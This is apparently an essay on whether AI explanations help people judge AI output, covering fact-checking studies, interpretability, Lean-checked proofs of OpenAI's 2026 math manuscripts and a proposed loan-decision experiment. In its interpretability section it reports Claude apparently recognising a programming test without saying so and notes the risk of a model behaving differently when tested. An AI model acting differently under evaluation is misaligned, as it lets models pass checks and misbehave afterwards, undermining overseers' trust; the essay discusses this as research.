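The evidence may sometimes be more useful than the AI's account of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less were more likely to use the evidence. This doesn't show that using either source changed how much people relied on the AI. But people who read the evidence can reach their own verdict, and they have a much better chance of noticing what the AI's argument left out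 than people who read only that argument.

### Familiar and unfamiliar reasoning

An AI that reasons as its user does shares her mistakes, but if familiar reasoning is easier to check, that could make up for it. Keswani and colleagues think familiar reasoning is probably easier to understand, but say that nobody has tested this directly. They cite research suggesting that people interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, and that setting their own perspective aside takes effort. In one study they cite, physicians particularly liked explanations that followed their natural thought processes. In another, specialists struggled with explanations that ignored how people in their field reason.

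The studies that come closest to varying how closely an AI's reasoning resembles its user's, done with dermatologists and military medics, measured trust and willingness to delegate. Neither measure shows that people made better decisions. Trust based on resemblance could also mislead a dermatologist. If she overlooks a melanoma because she focuses on the wrong feature, she will find the AI most convincing when it focuses on the same feature and overlooks the melanoma too.

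Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that it can help for an AI to reason differently from people. They cite a 2020 study in which AI that approached a problem differently caught errors that people missed and improved the team's results. So the evidence for resemblance is mostly about trust, while the evidence for difference is about performance. An AI could offer both benefits if it reached its answer in an unfamiliar way and then truthfully pointed to evidence that its user knew how to check.

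### Finding faults from the inside

Developers can use an account of a model's reasoning to repair the model as well as to judge its answers. For example, Claude answered some English questions in Russian, which showed that something was wrong. Descriptions of its activations then provided a clue to the cause, a set of faulty training examples. A program that compared the language of each question with the language of its answer might also have found those examples, if someone had thought to run it.

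The descriptions were more useful for the programming test, which Claude sometimes seemed to recognise as a test without saying so. This matters because a model that behaves differently during tests could pass them and still misbehave afterwards, although the finding doesn't show that Claude did so.

An internal number can also be useful when nobody knows what it represents. Engineers could look for map errors like the one in Nottingham by listing the roads that the Google Maps planner gives the largest bonuses.

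Simpler methods can also work. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with hints, reading the written steps worked for mathematics. A fair test of interpretability would be to plant faults in several models and give two teams of developers equal time to find and fix them. Both teams would have the training data and could question the models, but only one could examine the activations. The value of looking inside would be the additional faults that this team found and fixed.

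### Proofs that people can trust without following

People can sometimes check an answer without knowing the reasoning behind it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and rules. If the check succeeds, they can rely on the result even if nobody knows how the author found the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of these families.

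The Lean proofs covered fewer than half of the main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with a Lean proof, about a third of the total, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42%. When a result has a Lean proof, readers can trust that the formal conclusion follows, but the proof doesn't show whether the conclusion is new or important.

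The manuscripts without Lean proofs depend on people to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because one contained a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

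Even when Lean accepts a proof, people still have to understand the formal statement well enough to confirm that it expresses the intended claim. Mathematicians don't know, for example, whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. If a formal definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, the statement that there are infinitely many such pairs would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

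OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, had a different kind of mismatch. OpenAI released it in September with a written paper and a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A reader who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would have been relying on an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

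Mathematicians also want a proof to do more than show that a statement is true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Researchers had hoped that work on the problem would give them new tools for understanding complicated flows, and a proof that only confirms the result doesn't provide them.

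This supports part of Sandis and Harper's claim, because a proof is more useful to mathematicians when they can understand it. But they could learn a new technique from a clear rewrite of the proof without understanding how the model found it, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. The loan officer, however, can't check a prediction until the loan is due, so the AI's reasons may be the best evidence she has about whether to believe it.

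### A direct comparison of the two goals

A study of loan decisions could compare human-like reasoning with an intelligible account of unfamiliar reasoning. Researchers would use old applications, so that they knew who had repaid, and first ask each participant to judge some of them and explain her rule. They would then build two systems whose workings they could inspect. One would follow her rule, and the other would be just as accurate but use steps she wouldn't recognise. Participants would judge new applications in one of five groups:

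1. the familiar system's answers alone;
2. its answers with an accurate account of its reasoning;
3. the unfamiliar system's answers alone;
4. its answers with an equally accurate account;
5. the unfamiliar system's answers with its past success rate on similar applications.

The fifth group would show whether a simple record of performance was as useful as an explanation. Before the main task, everyone would predict their system's output for new applicants, which would test comprehension separately from trust. The main result would be how many applications each group judged correctly, compared with the score of the person alone or the system alone, whichever was higher. Researchers would also record how often the person and the system were both wrong, and how many disagreements the person settled correctly.

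Suppose the participants and both systems are each right in 80 cases out of 100, and that participant and system are both wrong in 14 cases with the familiar system but only 4 with the unfamiliar one. If participants settled 60% of their disagreements with the unfamiliar system correctly, they would be right in about 83 cases, but they would have to settle about 77% correctly to match that with the familiar system. Familiar reasoning could therefore lead to more correct answers, but only if it made the AI's mistakes considerably easier to recognise.

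If the accounts helped participants predict the unfamiliar system's answers but not recognise its mistakes, understanding the system would not have made it more useful for this task. The researchers could repeat the experiment with decisions that no later outcome can show to be right or wrong, such as which patient should receive a kidney. They could ask participants to reconsider each decision a month later, without seeing the system's answer, and count how many they still endorsed.
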